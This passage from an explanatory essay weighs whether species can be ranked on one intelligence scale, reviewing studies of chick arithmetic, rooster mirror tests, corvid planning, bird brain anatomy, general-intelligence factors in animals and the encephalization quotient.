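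Even within a single test battery, the measured gap between chimpanzees and humans depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each of Herrmann's 16 tasks counts equally, the children average 69%, the chimpanzees 59% and the orangutans 52%, so the gap between children and chimpanzees is about 1.4 times the gap between chimpanzees and orangutans. If the physical and social halves count equally, the averages are 71%, 52% and 46%, and the gap between children and chimpanzees is about three times the other. If only the physical half counts, there is no gap between children and chimpanzees.

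These calculations use the same answers from the same participants, so we couldn't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind. A percentage point also doesn't always represent the same amount of ability. Herrmann and colleagues warn against reading much into the percentages, because a guess had a 50% chance of being right on some tasks and no chance on others.

Testing human adults would make the ranking much clearer, since they would beat chimpanzees on most of these tasks and on nearly anything involving language. But the size of the gap would be no easier to measure, because most adults would score close to 100% on the battery and every chimpanzee would score zero on a test of algebra or essay writing.

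## What can chickens and other birds do?

Hinton presumably chose a chicken for his warning because people think chickens are stupid. Chickens are also among the animals whose early mental life psychologists know best. A chick can see and walk well within hours of hatching, so experimenters can test it before it has learned much. It also imprints, becoming attached to whatever conspicuous thing it first lives with, normally its mother. In a laboratory, a chick can imprint on a few plastic balls and will look for them when an experimenter hides them.

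### Adding and subtracting behind screens

Rosa Rugani and colleagues used this attachment in *Arithmetic in newborn chicks* (2009). They raised each chick with five identical objects. On its third or fourth day of life, the chick watched three of them disappear behind one screen and two behind another. The chicks tended to look behind the screen hiding three. They still did so when the researchers matched the two sets for total surface area or total length of outline, so they weren't just choosing the larger amount of material.

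The third experiment tested arithmetic. Once both sets were out of sight, the experimenter moved some of the objects, one by one and in full view, from one screen to the other. For example, if four objects start on the left and one on the right, and two then move from left to right, the left screen hides 4 − 2 = 2 objects and the right screen hides 1 + 2 = 3. The chick never sees either final total, so it has to remember roughly how many objects were behind each screen and update those numbers as objects move. The chicks tended to choose the screen that hid more objects at the end, regardless of the direction of the first or last move. The samples were small. A conference abstract of the same name by Rugani and Regolin (2009) gives 17, 16 and 20 chicks for the three experiments.

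Researchers later tested the limits of this ability. Rugani, Loconsole and Regolin (2017), in *A strategy to improve arithmetical performance in four day-old domestic chicks*, found that chicks couldn't tell three from four when identical objects disappeared one at a time, but could when some disappeared in pairs. Rugani, Loconsole and colleagues (2022), in *Processing Individually Distinctive Schematic-Faces Supports Proto-Arithmetical Counting in the Young Domestic Chicken*, found that chicks also passed if they had grown up with seven different schematic faces instead of seven copies of one face. For larger sets, Rugani, Rosa Salva and Regolin (2014), in *Lateralized mechanisms for encoding of object*, report scores from 36 chicks on a test in which guessing would produce 50%.

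| Hidden sets | How the objects appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Area or outline matched | Success |
| 3 or 4 | Identical, one at a time | Failure |
| 3 or 4 | Identical, as 2 + 1 and 2 + 2 | Success |
| 3 or 4 | Different faces, one at a time | Success |
| 4 or 5 | Identical, as 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 | Failure, unless the chicks rested for two hours between sessions |
| 5 or 10 | Identical squares, one at a time | 69% |
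| 5 or 10 | Area or outline matched | 53%, no better than guessing |
| 6 or 9 | Identical squares, one at a time | 67% |
| 6 or 9 | Area or outline matched | 50%, no better than guessing |

The chicks were evidently not counting, since anyone who can count finds three and four about as easy to tell apart as two and three. Psychologists usually explain the failure by a memory that can track only a few individual objects at once, without counting them. The chicks' success with different faces fits this account well, because different individuals are easier to tell apart.

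The failures with larger sets are harder to interpret. To give five squares the same total outline as ten small ones, the researchers had to make them so big that their total area was twice that of the ten. A chick that cared about both number and area would then have had a reason to choose either set. Only eight chicks took each matched test, four with outline matched and four with area matched, so the results can't show that chicks ignore number in large sets. They do rule out a simple preference for the screen where objects took longer to disappear. Ten objects take twice as long to disappear as five, so chicks with that preference would have passed the matched tests too.

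Other methods give better evidence that chicks respond to number itself. In an earlier experiment that Rugani and colleagues describe, chicks learned which of two quantities went with food, and told 6 from 9 and 10 from 20 even when area and similar cues couldn't help them. In *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) showed flashing dots to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The chicks distinguished between quantities when one was three times the other, even though the size, density and outline of the dots changed at random.

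Chicks therefore seem to be sensitive to number at or very near hatching. Most of this research comes from the neighbouring universities of Padua and Trento, whose researchers often work together. It would be more convincing if more groups elsewhere had repeated it.

The chicks' scores of 67% and 69% can't be compared directly with the similar scores that apes and children got on the addition task in the Primate Cognition Test Battery. The chicks were looking for companions, the apes and children were looking for a reward, and the quantities and procedures differed. At most, the comparison shows that keeping track of a small hidden sum is a poor reason to rank a chimpanzee above a chicken.

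Even a chick's preference for the larger group depends on its early experience. Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin (2026), in *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, gave day-old chicks six minutes with a group of five objects and a group of nine. Chicks that had lived with seven red balls spent about a minute longer near the group of nine. Chicks that had instead watched an hour of changing patterns, always with an even number of shapes, spent about 55 seconds longer near the group of five.

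Loconsole and colleagues attribute the second result to symmetry. Nine shapes can form three equal groups, but five, being prime, can't be divided equally, so a set of five looks unbalanced to a chick used to even numbers. An earlier study had found the same preference whether the prime number was the larger or the smaller of the pair. This one used only five and nine, so a preference for fewer shapes would have produced the same result. Both effects were also only modestly significant. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution in interpreting the larger-set tests, because a chick that doesn't go to the larger set may be able to tell the sets apart but want something else.

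### Small numbers on the left

In 2015 Rugani and colleagues reported in *Science* that chicks tend to associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Most people who read from left to right have a similar tendency, and react faster to small numbers on the left. Psychologists had long attributed the human tendency to reading and schooling.

Researchers trained three-day-old chicks to walk around a panel with five dots on it to find food. Then they offered two identical panels, one on each side. When both panels had two dots, the chicks went to the left one first about 70% of the time, as Scientific American reported, and when both had eight dots, they tended to go right. Chicks trained on 20 dots went left for eight and right for 32. Since chicks went right for eight dots after training on five but left after training on 20, their choice apparently depended on how the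 number compared with the familiar one.

Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, argued that the chicks could have been responding to how light or crowded the panels were rather than to number. Fewer black dots make a panel lighter and less crowded, and people tend to associate light with the left and dense displays with the right. The original study controlled for area, density and outline, but they argued that each control left at least one of these free to vary with number. They proposed reversing the contrast, so that more dots would make a panel lighter. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, answered that they had run three controls, including one that matched both the total area of the dots and the space the dots occupied.

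Another objection was that individual chicks might favour one side regardless of number. To address this, Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2020), in *Numerical magnitude, rather than individual bias, explains spatial numerical association*, also tested 48 chicks on the number they had trained with. The table shows how often the chicks chose the left panel.

| Squares on both panels | First 24 chicks | Second 24 chicks |
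|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| 5 (as in training) | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| 8 | 28.3% | 33.3% |

A chick with a fixed preference for one side would also have shown it with five squares, but on average the chicks showed no preference in that test. This answers the objection about side preferences but not the one about lightness and crowding, because all the squares were the same size, so eight covered four times the area of two. The effect has also been hard to find in other species. Rugani and colleagues acknowledge that studies that simply transferred their procedure failed, and that the successful ones had adapted it.

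Experience alters the chicks' behaviour too. In *Numbers Driving Space*, Felisatti, Macchinizzi and colleagues (2026) trained chicks to walk around three panels in a row, showing 2, 5 and 8 elements in either increasing or decreasing order. They then set the panels side by side. Chicks trained on the increasing series started from the left even when the 8 was there and the 2 was on the right, so they were not following the order of numbers they had learned. Chicks trained on the decreasing series showed no preference.

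This research is more useful for explaining why people associate small numbers with the left than for judging how intelligent chickens are. If chicks go left for small numbers without ever having read anything, reading can't be the only cause of such tendencies. But going left isn't an ability, and a chick that did it on every trial wouldn't be more intelligent for that reason than one that didn't.

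### Remembering what is hidden, and waiting for more

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Psychologists assess it by how complicated a disappearance an animal or infant can follow. Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and colleagues (1998) let five-day-old chicks watch a ball they had imprinted on go behind one of two screens, then made them wait before searching. The chicks still chose the right screen after about three minutes. When a partition blocked their view of the screens during the wait, they could wait only about one minute and still choose correctly.

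Chicks also seem to expect a hidden object to be behind something large enough to conceal it. Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara reported in 2011 that when an object had disappeared and only one of two screens was tall and wide enough to hide it, chicks searched behind that screen. The chicks had had almost no chance to learn this by watching objects disappear. Apes, parrots and crows have passed a harder test, in which the object is moved while hidden inside a container, but chickens have not.

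Adult hens can pass up a quick reward for a much larger one, at least when they have to wait only four seconds longer. Siobhan Abeyesinghe and colleagues (2005) let hens peck one of two keys. One gave three seconds of access to food after a two-second delay, and the other gave seven seconds of access after a six-second delay. The hens showed no clear preference. When the researchers raised the slower reward to 22 seconds of access, the hens mostly chose to wait. Researchers would need to test longer delays to find out how patient hens are, and use rewards that both species value equally to compare them with chimpanzees.

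### Roosters and the bird in the mirror

Researchers traditionally test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror, and watching whether it touches the mark. Some apes do, and Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008), in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, reported that some magpies do too, though a later attempt to replicate this failed. Some animals and people who can recognise themselves probably fail the test. Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*, point out that most children in industrialised countries pass by about 18 months, but that very few children in rural Kenya passed in one study.

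The researchers based their test on roosters' alarm calls. A rooster that sees a hawk overhead often calls when other chickens are present but tends to stay silent when alone. The researchers put each rooster in one half of an arena and projected a hawk's silhouette across the ceiling. In three conditions, the other half was empty, held another rooster in plain view, or was hidden by a mirror. In the fourth, a second rooster was hidden behind the mirror, to test whether its sound or smell was enough to prompt a call. They tested 50 roosters in one round and 18 in another, with three hawk silhouettes in each condition.

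The roosters called mainly when they could see another bird. In front of the mirror they were mostly silent, as they were when alone, even when there was a rooster behind it. The 18 roosters in the second round also took the traditional test, with pink powder as the mark, and all of them failed. Hillemacher and colleagues conclude that chickens "possibly" recognise their reflection as their own, and that the traditional test had failed to show this.

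The experiment shows that roosters don't treat a reflection like a real companion, but it doesn't show that they recognise themselves. A reflection makes no sound and copies every movement, so a rooster might not take it for another chicken at all. *Conscious birds*, a review, reports a similar result in pigeons, which show more signs of stress when they see a rival for food behind glass than when they see themselves. The pigeons could react this way without knowing whose reflection it is. Hillemacher and colleagues also note that a rooster keeps quiet in front of an unrelated rival, so his silence at the mirror could mean that he sees a rival there. Some hens do see one at first. In *Domestic chickens solving mirror-mediated spatial location tasks uncovering their cognitive abilities*, nine hens responded to their first mirror with threats or attacks.

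The roosters had 45 minutes beforehand to get used to the mirror. This makes it less likely that they took the reflection for an enemy, but it also gave them more time to learn that the bird in the mirror was harmless and irrelevant. A better test would require behavior that makes sense only if the rooster recognizes the reflection as his own. The mark test does this, and these roosters didn't pass it.

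### A generous reading of the chicken

Lori Marino, a neuroscientist who works in animal advocacy, gathered the evidence for chicken intelligence in her 2017 review, *Thinking chickens*. She credits chickens with some number sense, self-control, simple logical inference, complex communication and distinct personalities, and suggests that several of these may indicate self-awareness.

Marino gives an example of logical inference in hens. If a hen sees a stranger defeat a hen she knows ranks above her, she seldom challenges the stranger afterwards. She is more willing to try if the stranger loses. She behaves as though she had reasoned that any hen that beats her superior will beat her too. Marino adds that humans develop this capability at about age seven.

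That last comparison goes too far. Children solve such problems in words, with unfamiliar materials, at roughly age seven, whereas the hen is judging rank, which hens do every day. She might also manage it by becoming more wary of any bird she sees winning. Self-control in the key-pecking experiment does not establish self-awareness either, because the task doesn't require a hen to think about herself. The findings come from chicks a few days old, laying hens and fighting adults of different breeds, so nobody has shown that one chicken has all these abilities.

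Marino is often careful about details, and notes that there is still "much debate about what these abilities mean" when animals handle number. Her interest in how people treat chickens doesn't make the experiments wrong. Garnham and Løvlie, who do behavioural research on chickens and their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, also call the birds behaviourally and cognitively sophisticated in *Sophisticated Fowl* (2018). But the two reviews draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sets of results would be. A reader of either review will reasonably conclude that chickens are smarter than their reputation suggests, but will learn little about how they compare with other species.

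### Ravens take the apes' test

To make that comparison, researchers have to give birds and primates the same tasks. Simone Pika and colleagues did this in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). They adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery for ravens and gave it to eight hand-raised birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. They then compared the ravens' results with the 2007 results for chimpanzees and orangutans.

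The ravens did about as well as the apes on tests of quantities, causes, social learning, communication and theory of mind, but not on tests of space. They already had most of their skills at four months, so practice from repeating the tests can't explain the early scores.

The apes did so badly on social learning, however, that a raven could match them there by failing nearly everything. The study also compared only eight ravens with 138 apes, and people had raised all eight ravens by hand. That matters a great deal if Leavens and colleagues are right that contact with humans makes apes better at these tasks. Hand-raised ravens appear to reach the level of sanctuary apes on much of this battery. Ravens also matched chimpanzees on the cylinder task, a different kind of test, which adds a little support.

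Parrots make the ravens' result harder to generalise. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a review, notes that four parrot species, including African greys, have taken the full battery. Anastasia Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested them and reported in 2019 that they did badly on most of it. African greys do very well in other experiments, so the low scores may reflect the battery's design for animals with hands more than the parrots' intelligence. The ravens' good scores need the same caution, because if the battery can underestimate one clever species, we can't use its scores to rank that species against another.

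### Tools, plans and number words

In the wild, New Caledonian crows use tools to fish grubs out of wood. This skill is partly inherited. Ben Kenward and colleagues reported in 2005 that hand-raised young crows began using sticks without having seen anyone do it. So a crow's use of a stick is not by itself evidence of reasoning.

Romana Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave crows a problem they were less likely to solve by instinct. A crow had to use a stick to get a stone out of a tube, then use the stone to release meat from a box. Barriers kept each stage out of sight of the others, so the crow had to remember what was where. In some tests, another apparatus held a tool that was useless for getting the meat, so a crow that took any tool it found would have made a mistake. The crows mostly took the steps that led to the food. Few crows were tested, and they had learned the individual steps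 beforehand, but the experiment is good evidence that they could hold a short sequence in mind.

The best-known evidence of planning in ravens comes from Kabadayi and Osvath (2017). Five ravens learned that a particular stone would open a box of food. The researchers took the box away, offered the stone among other objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens usually picked the stone and later used it to open the box. They also saved a token they could trade with a person for food, even when the trade wouldn't happen until the next day.

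Critics, including Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues, replied that the ravens might not have thought about the future. In training, only the stone had led to food. An animal that learns by association comes to value anything that has regularly preceded a reward, so a raven that simply took the object it valued most would behave just like one that was planning. In 2018 Johan Lind supported this reply with a computer model that learned only by association and had no representation of the future. The model reproduced the results of the raven study and of similar studies with apes.

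An experiment can separate the two explanations by offering several tools that have all earned food, each useful for a different box. Past reward then doesn't favor any one tool, so the animal has to choose according to which box is coming. Markus Boeckle and colleagues did roughly this with New Caledonian crows in 2020. A crow saw which box was baited, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got to the box ten minutes after that. The crows picked the right tool for the box and ignored tools that had been useful before. The simplest associative explanation, that they choose whatever has earned food, doesn't account for this. They could still have linked each box to its tool in memory, without imagining the future. Nobody has settled how much of this applies to ravens.

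The psychologist Irene Pepperberg taught Alex, an African grey parrot, spoken English words for colours, shapes, materials and numbers. He could already label groups of up to six objects, and the numerals 1 to 6, when Pepperberg and Susan Carey (2012) tested whether he understood how number words work. They taught him the names of the numerals 7 and 8, and that both come after 6, but never used those names for groups of objects. When he then saw groups of seven and eight objects, he labelled them correctly.

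Alex seems to have inferred how many objects a number word stands for from its place in the counting list. Children take a long time to learn to do this, and most animals trained on numerals have had to learn each new quantity separately. The result comes from one bird that had decades of daily teaching, and it depends on people's judgments of what he said. It shows what a parrot's brain can learn to do but, like Kanzi's performance with imaginary juice, is weak evidence of what an average member of the species can do.

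### Thinking without a layered cortex

Anatomists once thought a bird's forebrain was mostly primitive tissue for instinct. In mammals, the cerebral cortex handles most perception, memory and planning. It is a folded sheet in which neurons typically form six layers. Birds have no such sheet. Their counterpart is in the pallium, the forebrain region that includes the cortex in mammals, and its neurons mostly sit in clusters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as having "no layers or columns".

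The clusters are real, but the wiring between them is more orderly than that description suggests. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls. In the parts of the pallium that process sensory information, the fibres ran in two directions at right angles, much as they do across the layers and along the columns of a mammal's cortex.

In simplified terms, the circuits for vision and hearing work similarly in mammals and birds. Signals from the eyes or ears reach the pallium through a relay called the thalamus. One group of neurons receives them, others combine them with further information, and another sends the result to regions that control behaviour. These groups are mostly different layers of the same patch of cortex in mammals, and mostly neighbouring clusters in birds. In Lorenzi and colleagues' experiment, activity in several such regions of the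 chicks' brains changed when the number of dots changed. One was part of the nidopallium caudolaterale, which in crows and pigeons does much the same work as a mammal's prefrontal cortex.

Birds also pack many neurons into a small space. A heavy brain makes flying harder, and AI Impacts suggests that this kept birds' neurons small and close together. A parrot or crow can therefore have as many neurons as a monkey with a much larger brain. Most neurons in a bird's brain are in the forebrain, whereas most in a mammal's brain are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

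The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and biologists have argued for over a century about whether it already had these circuits. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 compared the brain cells of chickens with those of mammals and other animals, and found both shared and separate features.

Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed the development of sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos. Neurons with the same function in adults formed at different times and in different places in the three species' embryos. A circuit inherited complete from a common ancestor would be expected to develop more similarly, so the researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Bastiaan Zaremba and colleagues mapped the cell types of the chicken pallium and found that inhibitory neurons were much alike in birds and mammals,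 while many excitatory ones had diverged. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. By that measure, neurons in the mesopallium, a region of the bird pallium, still resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

So comparable circuits seem to have evolved twice, from partly shared components. This matters for ranking species by their brain parts, as Yudkowsky did when he listed Einstein's prefrontal cortex and hippocampus. Crows have no six-layered cortex, yet they can outperform most mammals on several reasoning tasks. This doesn't show that the arrangement of a brain makes no difference. The chickens in these three studies have the same general brain plan as crows, but nobody has seen a chicken solve the crows' problem with the stick and the stone.

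### What chickens have not been shown to do

Chickens have not been shown to make tools, use one tool to get another, or choose a tool for a later task. No chicken has learned to name quantities as Alex did. There is no good evidence that chickens can anticipate what a mistaken individual will do, or revise a choice after learning that the evidence for it was misleading, as chimpanzees can.

Some of these gaps may exist because researchers haven't looked for these abilities in chickens. Researchers who want to study planning in a bird choose crows, partly because crows are known to be good at it, and use chickens to study newborn minds or farm welfare. But a missing result doesn't always mean that chickens have an ability no one has found. Chickens are among the most numerous and closely watched birds, with farms using more than 19 billion of them each year, and regular tool use would have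 been hard to miss. Crows are very likely better than chickens at most of the tasks in this paragraph and the previous one.

Even that comparison depends on which chickens and which tasks are chosen. Much of the evidence on chickens comes from chicks under a week old, whereas the crows and ravens tested were mostly months or years old. A newly hatched chick can walk round a screen to find something it has lost. A newborn crow is blind and can't do this, and a human baby needs many months to learn to. If the species were ranked at four days old, the chicken would be far ahead of both the crow and the human, simply because chickens hatch ready to fend for themselves.

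"Bird" is an even less useful label. The ancestors of chickens and crows diverged roughly as long ago as those of mice and humans, and nobody would assign a single level of intelligence to all mammals. AI Impacts asked 83 people to judge descriptions of two parrots and two monkeys that didn't name the animals. Each parrot had about as many neurons as one of the monkeys. Overall, people rated neither the birds nor the primates as more intelligent. Impressions of written descriptions are weak evidence about animal minds, but these judges at least couldn't rely on knowing which animals were birds, as people usually can.

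## Could general intelligence, brain size or neuron counts rank species instead?

Psychologists also use people's test scores to estimate g, the general factor, which many consider a better guide to intelligence than any single test result. If animals have a g too, it might provide the common measure that IQ does not. The other obvious candidates are physical measures, brain weight and neuron count, which stay the same whether or not the animal is hungry, frightened or interested in the test.

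### How psychologists find g

A psychologist gives many people several tests and calculates the correlation between the scores on each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores go together perfectly, 0 means they don't go together at all, and −1 means that people who do well on one test do badly on the other. Among people, nearly all these correlations are positive. The psychologist then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. In the simplest method, this sum is g, and a test's loading is its correlation with g.

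If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then

g's share of the variation = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five tests and correlations of 0.25, the first factor's share of the variation is (1 + 4 × 0.25) / 5, or 40%. Five tests with nothing in common would still give 20%, because each contributes a fifth of the variation. In a small sample, chance usually pushes the share above 20%. Careful researchers therefore shuffle the scores at random many times and check that the first factor's share is larger in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled data.

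Among people, g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores, but that doesn't mean g measures one thing in the brain. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes a model in which a child starts with separate abilities that help each other develop. For example, a good memory might help her learn words, which might then help her reason. Her test scores would eventually reflect a general ability that she didn't start with.

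### Mice, pigeons, pheasants and tamarins

The best evidence for general intelligence (g) in animals comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues test mice on five kinds of learning, including fearing a signal, telling smells apart and swimming to a particular spot. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variation in several of these mouse experiments. If every pair of tests were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.22 to 0.29.

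Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that nearly all the tasks in such mouse experiments involve navigation, so it's no surprise that the scores correlate. That is a fair objection to the mazes, but learning to fear a signal is not obviously a spatial skill. Matzel's group also compared g with 21 other measures in 43 mice, such as running speed, balance and reactions to stress, and found that neither fear nor physical fitness explained g. Mice with a higher g did explore more, but a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without learning any better.

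Evidence from birds is weaker. Flaim and Blaisdell gave 22 pigeons up to four tasks: learning which pictures go together, remembering a picture over a delay, adjusting when the rewarded choice changed, and reacting quickly. When they included reaction time, they found two factors, and neither had positive loadings on every task. Without it, they found one factor with positive loadings on all three remaining tasks. Running the analysis both ways was reasonable because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move its head. Still, the one-factor result rests on only three tasks and 22 birds of very different ages.

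Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, showed that the choice of tasks can affect whether a general factor appears. They gave nine tasks to 31 young pheasants that they had raised in the same conditions, and found no significant general factor across all nine. When they analysed every possible set of six tasks, 14 of the 84 sets did produce one, accounting for 28 to 35% of the variation. A researcher who had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported that pheasants have a g.

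*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, on 11 tasks. Every task had a positive loading on g, but most loadings were small. They ranged from 0.25 for grabbing a swinging raisin to 0.54 for the A-not-B task. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variation that goes with g, so g accounted for about 6% of the variation in the raisin task and 29% in the A-not-B task.

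### Do chimpanzees have a g?

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues returned to their chimpanzees and two-year-old children to see whether the same individuals did well on most of the Primate Cognition Test Battery. They found no general factor in the chimpanzees. According to Burkart and colleagues, the chimpanzees' scores fell into two groups, one for spatial tasks and one for a mix of physical and social tasks.

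The researchers didn't find a general intelligence factor (g) in the children either. Since psychologists regularly find g in people, the method may have missed it in chimpanzees too. Individuals' scores barely differed on some tasks, and the researchers had decided in advance which tasks belonged together.

William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees in 2014 and did report a g. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it, and they got similar results when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Their conclusion depends partly on whether the factors are rotated, a statistical step that redistributes the correlations so that each task belongs mainly to one factor. Their rotated analysis appeared not to have a general factor. Rotation tends to break one up, so Burkart and colleagues seem right to recommend leaving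 the factors unrotated when looking for g.

Chimpanzees therefore probably have something like a g, though it is only weakly related to performance on some tasks. In a later analysis of Hopkins's data, task loadings on g ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so a chimpanzee's g barely predicts its performance on the task with the lowest loading.

Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence from mice and primates fits a general ability (g) better than a mind consisting only of separate, specialised skills. In mice, g correlates with selective attention and working memory, as in people, and training a mouse's working memory raised its g. They admit that primate researchers had done few of these checks. For example, nobody had properly ruled out motivation or anxiety as an explanation for g in primates.

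Their critics mostly accepted the correlations but disputed what they mean. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) called general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Rosalind Arden had herself found a general factor in 68 border collies. But in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) objected both to inferring general intelligence from such correlations and to ranking species by cognitive ability.

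Banerjee and colleagues explain how a general factor (g) can coexist with specialised skills. If one animal's neurons all send signals a little faster than another's, it may do better at every task, even if it uses a different part of its brain for each, just as a faster processor speeds up unrelated programs. A general factor is therefore evidence about how individuals differ, but not strong evidence about how their minds work.

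### Why a g in each species doesn't rank them

Suppose that researchers have given three tasks to three animals from each of two species, P and Q. The numbers below are invented.

| Animal | Remembering a place | Opening a box | Telling smells apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| P2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| P3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Q1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Q2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Q3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Within each species, the same animal comes first on everything and the same animal comes last. The correlations are all 1, so g accounts for 100% of the variation, far more than in any real species. But this doesn't show whether P or Q is more intelligent. P is better at remembering places, Q is better at telling smells apart, and their total scores are equal. Calculating g separately for each species gives both an average of zero, much as separate norm groups would give both an average IQ of 100.

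Pooling all six animals in one analysis would not help either. The correlation between remembering places and telling smells apart would be −0.86, even though it is 1 within each species. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

To rank species, researchers need to calculate a factor from species averages, which Burkart and colleagues call capital G. Suppose four species average 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the first task, 1, 4, 5 and 9 on the second, and 2, 3, 6 and 8 on the third. The species come in the same order on every task, so one number per species summarises the results well and ranks the species. This could happen even if none of the four species had a g factor among its own members. Finding g in mice or chimpanzees is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking the two species.

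### The evidence for a factor across species

Robert Deaner and colleagues made the best case for such a factor in 2006. They collected published experiments that tested 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, on nine kinds of task, including tool use, detours and learning to reverse a choice. A single ranking, with the great apes at the top, correctly predicted which of two groups would do better in about 85% of comparisons.

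The 85% is the share of comparisons that G predicts correctly, and tossing a coin would get half of them right without explaining any variation. Other researchers have sometimes described the 85% as the share of variation that G explains, which would be a much stronger result. But 85% is still impressive, particularly since the animals came from many laboratories.

In 2002, Simon Reader and Kevin Laland compared 116 primate species by counting published reports of innovation, tool use and learning from others, rather than by using test scores. Species with more reports of one tended to have more of the others. In 2011, Reader and colleagues added deception and finding hidden or protected food. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation across 62 species, and it correlated with Deaner's ranking. AI Impacts puts the correlation between these field reports and laboratory results at 0.7.

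This agreement is the strongest evidence for a single scale of any kind. Fear of the equipment may affect how well a monkey does in a laboratory, and a field biologist's enthusiasm may affect how often tool use is reported in the wild, but neither can explain why the two measures agree. Burkart and colleagues add that Deaner's ranking also matches MacLean and colleagues' self-control scores, although they could compare only 11 species.

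But both kinds of evidence have problems. Amici and colleagues point out that Deaner's team combined experiments that had probably used different procedures for different species. Separate skills might also have evolved together. For example, if living in groups favoured both cooperation and reasoning, social species would be better at both, even if the two skills were otherwise unrelated.

Counting reports of innovation has problems too. In *Beyond Brain Size*, Logan, Avin and colleagues describe Corina Logan's attempt to count innovations in New Caledonian crows. She couldn't tell whether using the same technique with a different material should count as a new innovation. Many of the supposed innovations were also new only to the people watching, since crows across the island did them all the time.

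Amici and colleagues avoided combining different procedures by using results from individual animals tested in comparable ways. They analysed how 99 apes and monkeys of seven species performed on 17 tasks, covering inhibition, memory, following hidden food as it moved, and pulling in the right cloth or string. Overall differences between species accounted for 17% of the variation, and each species' particular strengths and weaknesses in those four areas accounted for another 17%.

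Burkart and colleagues answer that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that several of these species are close together on Deaner's ranking. The first point is a good one, because some tasks gave each animal only one trial. But noise would also obscure the species' particular strengths, which still mattered as much as their overall level. On these results, some primates do better than others overall, but a species' rank is a poor guide to what it is good at.

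Banerjee and colleagues tried to compare differences between species with differences within one. A single ranking of their individual tamarins predicted 64.5% of comparisons correctly, while Deaner's ranking of primate groups predicted 85%. Banerjee's team suggests that primate groups differ more in general ability than tamarins differ from one another. That may well be true, but group averages are more reliable than individual scores and would be easier to predict in any case. This alone could explain most of the gap.

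None of these studies ranks a chicken against a chimpanzee. Louis Lefebvre and colleagues have found that innovation, tool use and learning are also correlated across bird species. But combining bird and primate rankings would again require tasks that work the same way in both groups.

### Brain size and the encephalization quotient

Deaner's ranking went with brain size, which suggests skipping the tests and weighing brains instead. The largest brains belong to whales and elephants, however, and for a long time many researchers regarded that as a reason to correct for body size. A large animal has more muscle to control and more skin to feel with, so it might need a larger brain just to run its body. Harry Jerison, an American psychologist, proposed measuring what was left over. His encephalization quotient, or EQ, divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for a mammal of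 its size:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

An EQ of 1 means that a mammal's brain is as large as expected for its body mass. A 65-kilogram mammal has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. A human brain of 1,350 grams is about seven times that, so the human EQ is about 7.

The formula also makes an animal's score depend on how fat it is. A person whose weight rose from 65 to 130 kilograms while their brain stayed the same would drop from an EQ of 7 to 4.4. Logan and colleagues note that captivity makes some primate species heavier and others lighter but generally doesn't change their brain mass. Farmers have bred chickens to be several times heavier than their wild ancestors, which lowers the birds' EQ whether or not their intelligence has changed.

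EQ also predicts primates' performance less well than brain size does. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues reported that overall brain size, not EQ, was the best predictor of how primates ranked in their comparison. Gorillas were among the apes that ranked highest, yet a gorilla has an EQ of about 1.7 and a capuchin monkey about 2.7, based on the brain volumes from the cylinder experiment and typical body weights.

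### Counting neurons

The number of neurons in a gram of brain varies between species. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, helped develop a quick way to count neurons. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. They mix the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count those in a small sample, and use a stain to measure what share belong to neurons.

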